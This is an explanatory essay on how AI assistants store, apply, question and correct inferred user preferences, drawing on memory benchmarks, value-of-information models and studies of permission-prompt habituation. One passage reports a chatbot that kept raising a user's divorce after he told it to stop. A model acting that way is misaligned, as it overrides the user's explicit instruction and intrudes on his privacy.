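| Is only as confident as the evidence allows | 2.0 | 2.1 |
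| Asks for the missing information | 1.5 | 1.7 |
| Sticks to the facts in memory | 3.1 | 3.4 |

The models were much better at recognising conflicts than at acting on them, and every model scored lowest on asking the user. The gap was widest when the user's behaviour kept switching. In those cases they scored over 3.5 for sticking to the facts but only about 0.7 for asking. They described the history correctly and then recommended a fixed plan, as if the user would now keep to it.

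Related memories can hide this failure by making an answer look more personal. In one case, a student keeps restarting and abandoning the same 30-minute piano routine. With the six extra memories, GPT-4o suggested pop arrangements, daytime practice and printed fingering guides, all suited to this student. But it still didn't explain why the routine kept failing or ask what had made the student stop. Across the 60 cases, adding the six memories lowered the total score by 0.6 points according to one judge and 0.9 according to the other.

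The low scores for asking exaggerate the problem somewhat. The judges score each measure separately, so an answer that contains no question gets no points for asking, even if it gives good advice for both possible contexts. The user may not need to be asked, since they know which context applies. The scores are also approximate. Two human annotators gave the same score 59% of the time and were within one point 86% of the time.

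In the second track, the memory systems lost many conflicts before the model could ask about them. Yang and colleagues checked how often each system kept everything needed to understand the conflict. Letta did so in 91.7% of cases, Mem0 in 69.1%, A-Mem in 47.0% and MemOS in 46.2%. Models recognised and explained a fully preserved conflict about equally well whichever system had stored it, but did worse when only part of the conflict survived.

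When a memory loses information, it often loses a link between facts rather than a fact. It might record that the user declined some early meetings and took others, but not who the meetings were with. The assistant could still notice a contradiction, but it wouldn't know to ask whether overseas clients explain the difference.

### Choosing between asking and other actions

Yang and colleagues tried six simple rules that each decide every conflict in the same way. Three always pick a side, using the latest behaviour, the majority of the memories or a fixed ranking of sources, depending on the type of conflict. These three discard the information that makes the conflict hard. The majority rule was also often close to arbitrary, with a tie in 28.0% of its cases and a lead of at most one memory in 71.5%.

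The other three rules are more cautious. One is to always ask before giving advice, another is to always present the alternatives without choosing, and the third is to search the memories for opposing words and respond cautiously if there are any. The word search found only 18% of the conflicts, because most aren't expressed in opposing words.

In the researchers' own method, the Conflict-Aware Action Policy (CAAP), the model first notes what is uncertain and what is missing in each case, then picks one of six actions and writes an answer to fit it. The model's instructions are to choose the least cautious action that the evidence justifies, and to be more cautious when a mistake would do more harm. The table applies the six actions to the 9:00 request.

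| Action | What the calendar assistant could do |
|---|---|
| Commit | Decline 9:00 and offer 11:00 |
| Answer conditionally | Draft both replies and tell the user which one fits which case |
| Clarify | Ask the user whether overseas clients may book at 9:00 |
| Verify | Check whether the client has another free hour |
| Defer | Tell the client that an answer will follow tomorrow |
| Try something reversible | Reserve 9:00 in the user's calendar without confirming the call |

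The researchers compared CAAP with direct answers from the same model using the same memories, and GPT-5.4 scored the results. With Claude Sonnet 5, CAAP matched confidence to evidence better and covered more of the information relevant to the decision, especially in cases of switching behaviour and disagreeing sources. With GPT-4o, it matched confidence to evidence better, asked better questions and was more faithful to memory. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, confidence also matched the evidence better, but the answers covered less of the relevant information, so the overall score barely changed.

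The models' choices of action explain some of this difference. Without being told the type of conflict, Sonnet chose a reversible trial in 68% of cases with switching behaviour, a conditional answer in 52% of cases that depended on context, and verification in 74% of cases with disagreeing sources. Gemini committed to an answer in 37% of cases with switching behaviour and 40% of cases with disagreeing sources.

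These results support choosing an action case by case, but they don't rank CAAP against the fixed rules, whose scores Yang and colleagues present only as descriptive. The benchmark also puts some fixed rules at a disadvantage, because none of its cases has a single right answer and a rule that always picks one will look overconfident. This doesn't count against following the latest statement when the user has just said "from now on, book me from 8:30".

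### Alternatives to interrupting the user

Several of CAAP's actions let the assistant make progress without waiting for the user to answer. The best one for the 9:00 request depends mainly on whether a mistake can be undone.

The assistant can act first and report afterwards. For example, it might offer the client 11:00 and tell the user, "I moved your Singapore client from 9:00 to 11:00, because you usually keep early mornings free. Was that right?" This takes less of the user's attention than a question that holds up the booking, and it shows the user that the assistant turned down 9:00, so they can correct it. However, the report comes too late if the client has already gone elsewhere, and a user who doesn't respond may not have read it.

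A reversible choice gives the user time to object. Reserving 9:00 in the user's own calendar is easy to undo, while accepting the call and cancelling it the next day could annoy the client. For the 62 highest-stakes TANGLE cases, such as those involving a child's medication, Yang and colleagues count an answer as safe only if it puts off any harmful action until someone has checked the facts, or limits interim advice to reversible steps that can do little harm.

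The assistant can also test a change to the rule. For two weeks, it could pass early requests from clients on to the user instead of declining them. The user's answers would supply evidence that the log lacks because the assistant has been declining these requests, and the assistant wouldn't book anything the user might not want. The test would interrupt the user briefly several times, so it makes sense only for a rule that comes up often enough to matter.

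Finally, the assistant can collect its questions for a periodic review. This works best if it asks about the case and the rule separately. It might ask now only whether to accept Thursday's call, and wait until Friday to ask whether overseas clients in general may book at 9:00. By then, two more such requests may have arrived, giving the user several real cases to consider. Until the review, the assistant should apply the first answer only to Thursday.

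A user asked to review 30 rules at once may approve them all without reading, as can happen with constant questions, and the assistant would then record 30 confirmations that mean very little. The assistant should list only the few rules that it has used recently, has reason to doubt, and would apply differently depending on the user's answer. Each entry should show the cases in which the rule made a difference, since a user who sees "moved three clients to later times" is more likely to spot a problem than one who sees only "no meetings before 10:00".

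## Weighing the cost of asking against the cost of a wrong rule

An assistant wastes its user's time if it reconfirms a rule at every use, but wrong rules stay in force if it never asks. A simple calculation shows when a single question is worth asking. But it treats each request separately and assumes that users read the questions they answer. Either simplification can lead the assistant to ask at the wrong times.

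### One case at a time

Let $p$ be the probability that a stored rule holds for the request at hand, estimated by one of the methods described earlier. Applying a rule that doesn't hold causes a loss $L_1$, and ignoring a rule that does hold causes a loss $L_2$. The expected loss is therefore $(1-p)L_1$ if the assistant applies the rule and $pL_2$ if it ignores it. A reliable answer from the user removes the risk of either mistake and leaves only the cost of the question, $c$. The assistant should ask when

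$$c < \min\{(1-p)L_1,\ pL_2\}.$$

For the calendar rule "no meetings before 10:00", suppose the user needs 20 minutes to repair the mistake of wrongly turning away a client, loses 10 minutes when an unwanted early call is booked, and spends one minute answering a question.

| Probability that the rule holds | Expected loss from applying it | Expected loss from ignoring it | Cost of asking | Best choice |
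|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 19 | 0.5 | 1 | Ignore the rule |
| 0.50 | 10 | 5 | 1 | Ask |
| 0.90 | 2 | 9 | 1 | Ask |
| 0.97 | 0.6 | 9.7 | 1 | Apply the rule |

With these numbers, the assistant should ask whenever $p$ is between 0.10 and 0.95. An answer is most useful at $p = 2/3$, where applying the rule and ignoring it each have an expected loss of 6.7 minutes. If asking took more than 6.7 minutes, the assistant should never ask.

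Horvitz's *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999) describes much the same calculation in LookOut, a program that helped people schedule meetings from their email. LookOut estimated the probability that the user wanted to open the calendar or make an appointment. When the probability was low, the program did nothing; when it was in the middle, the program asked; and when it was high, the program went ahead. Users could set the two thresholds themselves or let the program calculate them from the value of each outcome.

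Horvitz also pointed out that these values change from moment to moment. An unwanted action disturbs someone more when they are concentrating on another task, so the program should then require more confidence before acting. LookOut waited longer before offering help with a long message, because users wanted to read it first. An assistant can therefore lower the cost $c$ by choosing a better moment.

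The right-hand side of the formula is the value of information, meaning how much the assistant can expect to gain by knowing the answer before it acts. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, apply this idea to language-model agents and credit it to Raiffa and Schlaifer (1961) and Howard (1966). Let $V(b)$ be the expected value of the best action given the agent's beliefs $b$, and let $b_y$ be its beliefs after the answer $y$. The value of a question $q$ is then

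$$\mathrm{VoI}(q) = \sum_y P(y \mid q, b)\, V(b_y) - V(b).$$

The agent asks the most valuable question if its value exceeds $c$, and otherwise acts. This test also covers unreliable answers, which are worth less because they change the agent's beliefs less.

An agent that asks whenever its confidence is below a fixed level ignores how much a wrong answer matters. Dong and colleagues tested this by mixing a guessing game about animals, worth 1 point per correct answer, with medical diagnoses worth 10. With the same penalty per question, their agent kept asking about the diagnoses for several rounds after the fixed-threshold agent had stopped.

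With Gemini 2.5 Flash, the method beat the best tuned alternative by up to 1.36 points when the penalty for each question was 0.05 points or less. At penalties of 0.10 and 0.20 it did worse, and at 0.20 the best policy was to ask nothing. The comparison favours the alternatives because the researchers chose the best one separately for each penalty, but an agent that calculates the value of its questions can still ask too many.

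### Corrections, irreversible actions and unreliable probabilities

An assistant can also learn by acting and letting the user correct it. Suppose it tells the user that it has moved the client to 11:00, and the user can reverse this in two minutes. Then $L_1$ is 2 instead of 20, and the expected loss at $p = 0.90$ is 0.2 minutes, so asking is no longer worth the minute it takes.

*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) describes REVOIR, an agent that makes this comparison. It simulates the user's likely answers and corrections, then picks the option with the higher expected value after costs. In a test with ambiguous factual questions and a small Llama model, REVOIR needed fewer questions and corrections in total when the user could correct the agent's answers, while every other method needed more.

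REVOIR also did well on simulated cooking tasks with hidden preferences, such as non-dairy milk. Without examples of other users, it satisfied about as many preferences as an agent that always asked, while asking one eleventh as many questions. The users in both tests were simulated, so none of them got tired of answering or overlooked a mistake.

Asking becomes more worthwhile when nobody can undo the action. Suppose the client will go elsewhere if the assistant turns them away, and this loses the user the equivalent of 600 minutes. At $p = 0.97$, applying the rule has an expected loss of 18 minutes and ignoring it 9.7, so the assistant should ask. If it can't reach the user in time, it should accept the call, even though the rule is very probably right.

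For the rule "never order food with nuts", the irreversible mistake is to ignore the rule when it holds. If the assistant applies it unnecessarily, the user only misses a dish they would have enjoyed. If that loss is smaller than the burden of a question, asking is never worthwhile under the formula, and the assistant should follow the rule even when the rule is probably wrong. High stakes don't always justify a question, because sometimes one of the actions is safe.

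All these results depend on $p$, which may be badly calibrated. Suppose the assistant estimates 0.97, but such rules hold in only 85% of cases. It applies the rule without asking, at an expected loss of 3 minutes instead of the 0.6 it calculated. Asking would have saved the user 2 minutes on average. If the assistant instead estimates 0.90 when the true figure is 0.99, it asks unnecessarily and wastes 0.8 minutes.

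An unnecessary question loses at most the cost of asking, while overconfidence can lose nearly all of $L_1$. An assistant that doesn't trust its estimates should therefore lean towards asking, at least while the cost of asking is low. Dong and colleagues found GPT-4 and Gemini reasonably calibrated in the animal game but less so in medical diagnosis. Neither test involved rules learned from a user's behaviour.

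### One question for ten uses

At $p = 0.97$, the single-case formula tells the assistant to apply the rule. If the next request looks the same and nothing has changed the estimate, the assistant reaches the same conclusion again. Over ten such requests with no correction, the expected loss is

$$10 \times 0.03 \times 20 = 6 \text{ minutes}.$$

One question at the start would have taken one minute. The assistant can therefore decide correctly each time, by its own calculation, and still keep a wrong rule in force. For repeated use, the formula replaces $(1-p)L_1$ with $n(1-p)L_1$, where $n$ is the number of expected uses. Two uses are enough to justify the question here. With ten uses, the assistant should ask unless $p$ is above 0.995, compared with 0.95 for a single use.

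This result assumes that the rule holds either for all ten requests or for none, as when the assistant inferred it wrongly or the user's preference has already changed. If the 3% is instead the chance that each request is an exception, the expected loss is still 6 minutes, but one answer can't remove it. The assistant would have to ask ten times, which would take ten minutes, so it should apply the rule without asking.

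The result also assumes that the user never notices when the rule is applied wrongly. In the next table, the user can notice, and the first correction ends the rule and takes no extra time.

| Chance that the user corrects each wrong use | Expected loss over ten uses |
|---|---|
| 0% | 6.0 minutes |
| 10% | 3.9 minutes |
| 50% | 1.2 minutes |
| 100% | 0.6 minutes |

Asking is worth the minute it takes in every row but the last. For rules that make the assistant decline things such as meetings, the first two rows are probably the most realistic, because the user rarely hears about what the assistant declined.

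Finally, the answer must stay true for all ten uses. If preferences change, the assistant has to ask again at some point, and the best interval depends on how often the rule comes up. Suppose the assistant uses the rule $u$ times a month, the user changes their mind with a small probability $\lambda$ per month, and nobody corrects the assistant between questions. Asking every $T$ months costs $c/T$ minutes per month, and the stale rule costs about $u\lambda L_1 T/2$. The total is smallest when

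$$T = \sqrt{\frac{2c}{u\lambda L_1}}.$$

For a rule that is used once a month and has a 1% monthly chance of changing, this gives about three months between reconfirmations. The single-case formula gives about five months, by which time the chance that the rule still holds has dropped to 0.95. A rule used four times as often needs reconfirming only twice as often.

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues describe REVOIR's estimate as myopic because it covers only the next step. Their method and that of Dong and colleagues also stop counting benefits when the current task ends, so neither would ask a question whose main benefit comes in later sessions, which is the kind needed for a persistent rule.

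### When users stop reading the questions

The calculation so far strongly favors asking, but it assumes that the user thinks about each answer. The best recent evidence on whether users do comes from coding agents, which often ask for permission before running a command.

According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of these prompts. Most of the commands are probably safe, so that figure alone doesn't show carelessness. In a more direct test, 1,053 paid testers worked on coding tasks, and partway through each session one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

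Anthropic published these results to support replacing most prompts with an automatic check. The testers also were not risking their own files. Those who clicked quickly may have been more likely to reach 50 prompts, which could explain part of the decline. But the difference is large, and it fits what other researchers have found over longer periods.

*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code written by AI agents. The reviewers approved 30.1% of the agents' work in the first half of their reviews and 36.8% in the second half, and wrote fewer comments as they gained experience. Approval of human-written code fell across the same projects, so reviewers weren't simply becoming more lenient. Yu and colleagues think habituation is the most likely explanation, but they can't rule out that the agents' code improved.

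Some users don't answer at all. In *Having Lunch Now* (2025), a study of an assistant that contacted people about their daily plans, 12 participants left the assistant's last message unanswered in 109 of 336 conversations. The paper notes that some of them may have meant to reply but felt that the conversation had moved on.

Questions can also make users less careful afterwards. In *Is That Clear?* (2026), people who had answered clarifying questions spent an average of 55.0 seconds reviewing the assistant's response, compared with 80.7 seconds for those who hadn't. They spent less time on wrong responses as well as right ones. If the same happens with stored rules, asking a question makes users less likely to catch later mistakes, so the assistant gets fewer corrections that would help it fix a wrong rule.

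Suppose the user reads a question with probability $a$, and otherwise confirms the rule without reading it. At $p = 0.90$, a question saves 2 minutes on average if the user reads it, so it saves $2a$ minutes overall. If the interruption still takes one minute, asking is worthwhile only if the user reads more than half of the questions. One question that covers ten uses at $p = 0.97$ saves $6a$ minutes, so it can be worthwhile even if the user reads only one in five.

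Habituation can make even that question a waste of time. If users read reconfirmations only as often as the testers caught dangerous commands, 13.6% of the time, the question would save 0.8 minutes and take one minute. The two tasks are different, so this is only an illustration. An unread confirmation does further harm if the assistant treats it as real and raises its estimate of $p$.

Each question can also reduce the attention that later ones get. Suppose one more question makes the user 1% less likely to read each of the next 20, and each of those would save 2 minutes if read. The extra question then loses the user another $20 \times 0.01 \times 2 = 0.4$ minutes. At $p = 0.94$, where applying the rule has an expected loss of 1.2 minutes, this is enough to make asking worse than applying the rule. Dong and colleagues assign the same penalty to every question and acknowledge that this simplifies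 how people's attention works.

Agents can adjust how much they ask when they know that the user's time is valuable. In *LHAW* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 64.9% of its task checkpoints when the prompt described a supervisor waiting to answer questions, and 56% when it described an executive, but it gained more from each question to the executive. *Ask Less, Ask Better* (2026) explores another approach, which is to give the agent an interruption budget. With a fixed number of questions per week, the agent only has to rank its questions and doesn't need to know exactly how much each one burdens the user.

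### Learning how much the user wants to be asked

Some users want to approve everything, while others would rather fix an occasional mistake. An assistant could learn which a user prefers from how they react. *Why Bother Me Again?* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents MemPABench, a benchmark that tests whether current memory systems can do this.

The benchmark has four simulated users based on characters from the TV series *The Big Bang Theory* and *The Office*, with names and other identifying details changed. Each user has 14 preferences about the assistant's behavior, such as how much it explains, how often it contacts them unprompted and how much it does on its own. These preferences can differ between work and personal life. The users never state their preferences and only react to what the assistant does.

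Each user's history covers 99 sessions over four months. In five of them, something goes wrong, so the user changes one preference. For example, a user whose assistant sent a message too early might want to confirm such messages from then on. Short tests then check whether the assistant chooses the right behaviour. The table gives averages over four language models.

| What the assistant has | Right choice | Right in both work and personal life, where they differ | Right both before and after a change |
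|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 49.6% | 21.8% | 11.2% |
| Retrieval (Mem0, MemOS or plain search of past messages) | 49.9% to 50.0% | 19.9% to 22.2% | 10.8% to 15.0% |
| A memory file that the model reads in full | 59.2% | 14.4% | 25.4% |
| The correct preference | 99.0% | 99.5% | 98.3% |

Random choices would be right 45.2% of the time, so the retrieval systems added almost nothing. The search was often the problem. In a sample of tests, an applicable preference reached the model in 7 of 334 cases with retrieval, compared with 60 of 111 with the memory file. In one case, all the systems had stored a user's objection to an unprompted reminder. The three retrieval systems returned other material, and the assistant chose to contact the user often.

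The memory file avoided this problem because the model always read all of it, but it didn't keep preferences to their contexts. One user asked the assistant to handle personal matters one task at a time. The file recorded this as a general rule, and the assistant usually followed it at work too, where the user wanted something else. Across all preferences that differed between contexts, the assistant applied a preference from one context in the other in 26.9% of cases. An assistant with this flaw could learn that a user doesn't want to be asked questions about work, and then message the user's family without checking.

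Some users wanted the assistant to ask several questions to gather missing information, but even when the models were told this, they often asked too few and guessed the rest. These results come from four fictional characters, and only 18 pairs of preferences differed between contexts, so the exact rates may not carry over to real users. But the gap between the memory systems and the last row is too large to come from the choice of characters alone.

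### "Stop asking me" is also a rule

A user who says "stop asking me about early meetings" has stated a rule about the assistant's questions. An assistant may also infer such a rule when its user keeps clicking "yes". This inference is weak because repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or a need to keep moving rather than growing trust, as *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) points out. The Decoder reports that new users of Claude Code let it act without approval in about 20% of sessions and that experienced users give it more autonomy. Experienced users may do so because they trust it more or because they are tired of the prompts.

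Either version of the rule can become outdated. The user may start a job in which a missed call matters more, or lose a client because the assistant didn't check. An outdated rule of this kind is especially hard to notice because it stops the assistant from asking the questions that would reveal the problem. Even asking whether the user still wants no questions would break the rule.

One solution is to treat the request as information about $c$. A user who objects to a question that would have saved 2 minutes on average is indicating that the interruption is worse for them than losing 2 minutes. They aren't saying that the assistant's 10:00 rule is certain to be right. The assistant could raise $c$ from 1 to 5, for example, for questions about early meetings. It would then stop asking in ordinary cases but still ask when turning away a client could lose the user 600 minutes, because that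 question saves 9.7 minutes.

This interpretation doesn't apply if the user has said "never ask me, whatever happens", because asking anyway would disregard a clear instruction. The assistant can still choose a reversible action, and it can raise the no-questions rule in a periodic review or after the user reverses one of its decisions. The record should keep the user's exact words and the topic, so that "stop asking about early meetings" isn't later read as "ask nothing".

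Claude Code already limits some permissions of this kind. Anthropic reports that 62% of users have turned permission checks off or chosen "don't ask again" for shell commands. In its automatic mode, the program suspends stored permissions broad enough to allow any code to run, and checks those commands itself. The permissions apply again when the user leaves that mode. This keeps interruptions low while still checking the riskiest actions. But an automatic check can only detect commands that look dangerous, and can't determine whether this user would like a call at 9:00.

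### Asking rarely or asking early

One reason to ask rarely is that most stored rules are probably right, if they last about as well as the interests that Jiang and colleagues traced. Most questions would therefore confirm what the assistant already assumed, and each would make the user less likely to read the next. Users who face too many prompts may also start letting the agent act without approval. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents' handling of files, and in 80 of them the user had done this. The paper attributes this to excessive and uninformative prompts. Because these are reports of problems, they can't show how often users do this.

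Those who favour asking early can reply that a wrong rule does the most harm when the assistant discovers it late. An early question can improve every later use of the rule, and the user is more likely to read the first question than the fiftieth. Waiting for corrections works only if the user sees the mistakes. Language models also tend to ask too few questions by default. In tests by Nguyen-Hien and colleagues, GPT-5.4-mini asked for very few clarifications when it had more time to reason, apparently because it used the time to improve its answer rather than to look for missing information.

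Some evidence also suggests that people make better decisions about a concrete case than in advance. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) compared people who approved an agent's actions one at a time with people who wrote standing policies for it. In the initial sample, the policies blocked 25 percentage points less overreach than case-by-case approval. Only 16 people in that sample wrote policies, so the true difference could be from about 10 to 40 points. Still, the result suggests that an assistant shouldn't rely on one general answer for every later case.

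| Condition | Favours asking early | Favours asking rarely |
|---|---|---|
| Expected uses of the rule | Many, all depending on the same answer | Few, or each with its own exceptions |
| Mistakes | Hidden from the user, or irreversible | Visible and easy to undo |
| Estimate of $p$ | Based on little evidence, or badly calibrated | Tested against many of the user's own decisions |
| The user's attention | Few recent questions, and considered answers | Many recent questions, and quick approvals |

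For many rules, the assistant can ask one good question early on and then not ask again until something changes. The calendar assistant might ask about the 10:00 rule the first time it would turn away an overseas client, and then not again for several months. It shouldn't ask much earlier, because right after the three refusals the user may never have thought about overseas clients, and a quick answer about an imaginary call could be a poor guide to what they will want when a real client asks.

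## How users inspect and correct stored rules in current assistants

If an assistant rarely asks users about its rules, they have to find the wrong ones themselves. *Your Chatbot Has a Long Memory. That Isn’t Always a Good Thing*, a Wall Street Journal article reprinted in Hindustan Times, reports that the major assistants all let users turn memory off and offer some way to view, edit or delete what is stored. But what users can view may not include every rule or show which ones the assistant only inferred.

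### What ChatGPT users can see and change

OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT* describes two versions of the feature. The older version keeps a list of saved memories, including ones the user asked for and ones ChatGPT saved on its own. The newer version keeps a broader summary of the user, which it continually updates from sources such as past chats, files and connected apps. The page doesn't mention any label for inferences, so a rule such as "no meetings before 10:00" might look the same whether the user typed it or ChatGPT inferred it.

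Users can correct the summary by typing a correction or highlighting the passage they want to change. However, the summary may omit details that ChatGPT can still use, so a rule can affect answers without appearing there. ChatGPT partly addresses this by listing sources below some answers, such as an old chat or a saved memory. Users can open a source, mark it as not relevant or, in some cases, delete it. This shows them a rule when it affects an answer, though the list may be incomplete. The list also needs an answer to appear below, so a calendar assistant that turns down a client by email without telling the user has nowhere to show its sources.

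Removing a rule completely can take several steps. Deleting a chat may leave a saved memory created from it, and deleting the memory leaves the chat. OpenAI advises users to delete both and to remove the information from the summary, archived chats, files and connected apps. Otherwise ChatGPT may learn the same thing again. For example, OpenAI warns that a user who turns memory off and later turns it back on may get new memories from old chats. HabitusMem can also relearn a rule if someone deletes its line but leaves the evidence in the log.

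Users can also choose "Don't mention this again", which reduces future references to a piece of information without deleting its source. This option suits a painful subject better than a rule about meetings, because the 10:00 rule causes harm whenever the assistant follows it, even without mentioning it. The page also suggests telling ChatGPT not to use the information, which would be clearer for such a rule.

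On some plans and platforms, saved memories have a version history, and users can restore an earlier version by date. The page doesn't describe a version history for the summary, which changes more often.

OpenAI has published some measurements of ChatGPT's newer memory. Its score for "preference adherence" rose from 55.3% in 2025 to 71.3% in 2026, according to Windows Report's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Memory With Smarter Recall and Better Personalization*. The increase doesn't show whether ChatGPT also got better at dropping preferences that no longer hold, because an assistant can raise its adherence by applying stored preferences more often.

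### ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Codex compared

*Claude's memory is like the movie "Memento", and that's a good thing* (Gonzalez, 2026) describes several layers of memory in Claude, all under the user's control. *ChatGPT, Gemini, and Claude quietly get worse over time* (Grush, 2026) reports that an activity log has largely replaced Gemini's old list of memories. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, keeps its memory in text files on the user's computer, according to ClawBeat's *Agents memory* (2026), which summarises a blog post.

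In the table, "not documented" means that OpenAI's help page doesn't mention the feature. "Not checked" leaves open whether the feature exists.

| | ChatGPT | Claude | Gemini | Codex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marks inferred entries | Not documented | Not checked | Not checked | Keeps them in separate files from the user's instructions |
| Shows the source | Below some answers | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked |
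| Lets users edit or delete entries | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, as text files |
| Limits entries in scope | Yes, to one project | Not checked | Not checked | Notes project boundaries in the files |
| Suppresses an entry without deleting it | "Don't mention this again" | Not checked | Yes, users can block specific information | Not checked |
| Version history with restore | For saved memories, on some plans | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked |
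| Updates entries by itself | Yes | Not checked | Not checked | Yes |
| Asks when a new case conflicts | Not documented | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked |

Codex separates stated rules from learned ones most clearly. The user's explicit instructions go in AGENTS.md, and the memories Codex generates go in a separate folder. One model extracts notes from finished sessions, and an agent then merges, updates and deduplicates them. A later merge might undo a user's correction to a generated note, so AGENTS.md is probably a safer place for corrections.

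Anthropic offers developers more control than a typical memory page does. *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* describes memories stored as files, with an audit log that shows which agent and session each memory came from, and developers can roll back changes. In the same product, a process called "dreaming" reads a memory store and up to 100 past sessions, then builds a new store without the duplicates and outdated entries. The Decoder reports that the original store stays intact, so a developer could compare the two before adopting the new one. End users would benefit from these tools only if developers passed them on.

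### How OpenAI's example keeps a request temporary

OpenAI's *Context Engineering for Personalization* is a tutorial for developers, not a description of ChatGPT. Its example is an AI travel agent with two lists of notes, global notes that apply to every trip and session notes that apply only to the current one. If instructions conflict, the user's latest message takes precedence, followed by the session notes and then the global notes.

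The user in the example usually prefers aisle seats but asks for a window seat "this time" to sleep. The agent saves a session note that begins "This trip only" and looks for a window seat. When the session ends, another model merges the session notes into the global list. It is instructed to drop any note that is clearly temporary, such as one containing "this time", "this trip" or "tomorrow". The agent's instructions allow a lasting change only if the user signals one with words such as "from now on". In the published run, the user's vegetarian diet became a global note but the window seat didn't, so the next trip starts with the aisle preference again.

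The method depends heavily on wording. Nothing in a bare "window seat, please" shows that the request is temporary. If the agent saved it as a preference, the merge would keep it over the aisle note because it is newer, and a one-time request would replace the user's usual preference.

A session can also end before the assistant has applied the instruction. If the user asks for the window seat on Monday and books in a new session on Wednesday, the merge has already dropped the note. A calendar assistant would forget "9:00 on Thursday is fine" before Thursday came. Keeping each note until an expiry date would avoid this.

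The code can also make a temporary note permanent. If the merging model's reply isn't in the required format, the software adds all the session notes to the global list unchanged. The next session then starts with the global note "This trip only: prefers a window seat to sleep". The agent could easily take "this trip" to mean the new one, and its instructions are to prefer the newer of two conflicting notes in the same list.

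Even a successful merge can drop a qualifier or change a note's meaning. In the published run, "User usually prefers aisle seats" became "Prefers aisle seats". The user's message "Remember that I am vegetarian" became "Prefers vegetarian meal options when traveling", which turns a diet into a travel preference. The agent treats global notes as defaults unless the user has called them non-negotiable, so it might give up the vegetarian meal to get a cheaper flight. Each merge overwrites the old list and clears the session notes, so nobody could restore the original wording from the agent's memory.

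If the user did switch to window seats for good, the agent would have two conflicting records. The merge would change only the notes, and the aisle preference would remain in a structured profile, which takes priority over the notes in the tutorial. OpenAI suggests telling the agent to follow the user when they give a new value for a profile field, but the code never updates the field.

The tutorial gives two rules for when to ask. Under the first, the agent asks a clarifying question whenever memory conflicts with the user's request. Under the second, which is in the agent's actual instructions, it follows the user and asks only if a memory materially affects the booking and the user's intent is unclear. The agent asks a good question of this kind in the published run. Before the user has mentioned seats, it asks whether to keep the aisle preference for all legs, including any overnight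 flight. The question reconfirms the rule for a case it may not fit, and the user asks for a window seat just afterward.

The order of precedence settles conflicts only when the user has said something. When an overseas client emails to request a 9:00 call, the user has sent no new message and there is probably no session note, so the global rule applies by default. The travel agent mostly avoids such mistaken rules by saving only what the user states or clearly confirms, but an assistant that learns from declined meetings doesn't have this protection.

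### True facts and wrong guesses in the wrong place

Brian Del Rosario, a software engineer in Utah, told a chatbot that he and his wife had separated, so that it wouldn't include her in a trip he was planning. Hindustan Times reports that the chatbot, which it doesn't name, then kept bringing up the divorce. It suggested that the divorce might be stretching him thin when he asked for help with his schedule, and blamed the divorce when he complained about a bad day at work. He told it to stop offering opinions on the subject, but he says it "wouldn't let go of it".

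The stored fact was true, and Del Rosario needed the chatbot to use it for travel. If he had deleted it, the chatbot might have included his wife in its plans for the next family trip again. The record needed a scope that limited when the chatbot used it. The closest he came to setting one was using separate chatbots for different parts of his life and an anonymous mode for sensitive topics. The same chatbot also remembered that he wanted to lose weight, and brought this up when he asked for restaurants on holiday, where he didn't intend to diet. The holiday was an exception to his goal, so the record didn't need correcting.

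In a hypothetical example from Google, its Personal Intelligence feature, which can draw on a user's Gmail, Photos and YouTube activity, finds hundreds of photos of the user at a golf course and concludes that he loves golf. He actually goes there for his son, and has to tell the chatbot that he doesn't like golf. An assistant that counted each photo as separate evidence would be almost certain of the false preference, even though all the photos have the same cause.

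Grush reports that he once ran a pretend investment exercise with a chatbot and made clear that it was only for fun. Almost six months later, while he was planning real investments, the chatbot told him how much one of his imaginary shares had gained. It had remembered the investment but not that it was imaginary. Grush recommends an incognito mode for experiments like this, but users have to know in advance which conversations they won't want remembered.

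These accounts come from people who noticed the problem, so they can't show how common it is. They also overrepresent mistakes that are easy to see. Del Rosario could object because the chatbot kept mentioning the divorce. The article describes a less visible case, in which someone mentions money worries and weeks later gets career advice that favours higher-paying jobs. If the chatbot doesn't mention the memory, the user has no obvious reason to look for one.

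### What Claude's Pokémon notes show about pruning

If an assistant kept fewer notes, users would have fewer to check. Anthropic's *The components of agent memory* (6 November 2026) examines what Claude models write down. In one comparison, two models each played the video game Pokémon Red for about 10,000 steps with a folder for notes. Players earn badges by beating gym leaders, so badges measure progress.

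| | Sonnet 3.7 (older model) | Fable 5 (newer model) |
|---|---|---|
| Files | 413, in 225 folders | Ten |
| Length of notes | Nearly 1,000,000 characters | About 43,000 characters |
| Badges | One | Four |

These figures come from Qubit's *Az Anthropic álmodni tanítja az AI-modelljeit, hogy kijavítsák a saját emlékeiket* (2026). In *Anthropic 揭秘 Claude 智能体记忆架构*, another account of the report, 杨 (2026) counts nine files for Fable 5.

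Sonnet 3.7 recorded nearly everything, often in a separate file for each battle, item or character. The notes soon went out of date, and the model spent more and more time tidying them. At one point it created and deleted files for 17 steps without making a move in the game. Fable 5 wrote down only what the game wouldn't show it again, such as strategies it had tried. It didn't record its money or position because it could always read them off the screen.

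The comparison doesn't show how much the pruning helped. Fable 5 is a more capable model and might have won more badges with any set of notes, and Thomas points out in *Claude tournait en rond dans Pokémon* that Anthropic compared only one run per model. A fixed rule about what to keep may also do worse than the model's own judgement. According to 杨, memory helped a model less when the researchers told it to record only its failures.

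Another test comes closer to isolating the effect of a correction. Claude's notes said that a building was on the east side of a cave, but it was at the west entrance. Each time Claude left the building, it therefore acted as if it had already crossed the cave. It fell off the same ledge three times, walked back to the previous town and never reached the city beyond the cave. The researchers then ran "dreaming" on the same notes, in which Claude compared them with the exact log of the session and corrected the mistake. With the corrected notes, it reached the city in just under 2,000 steps.

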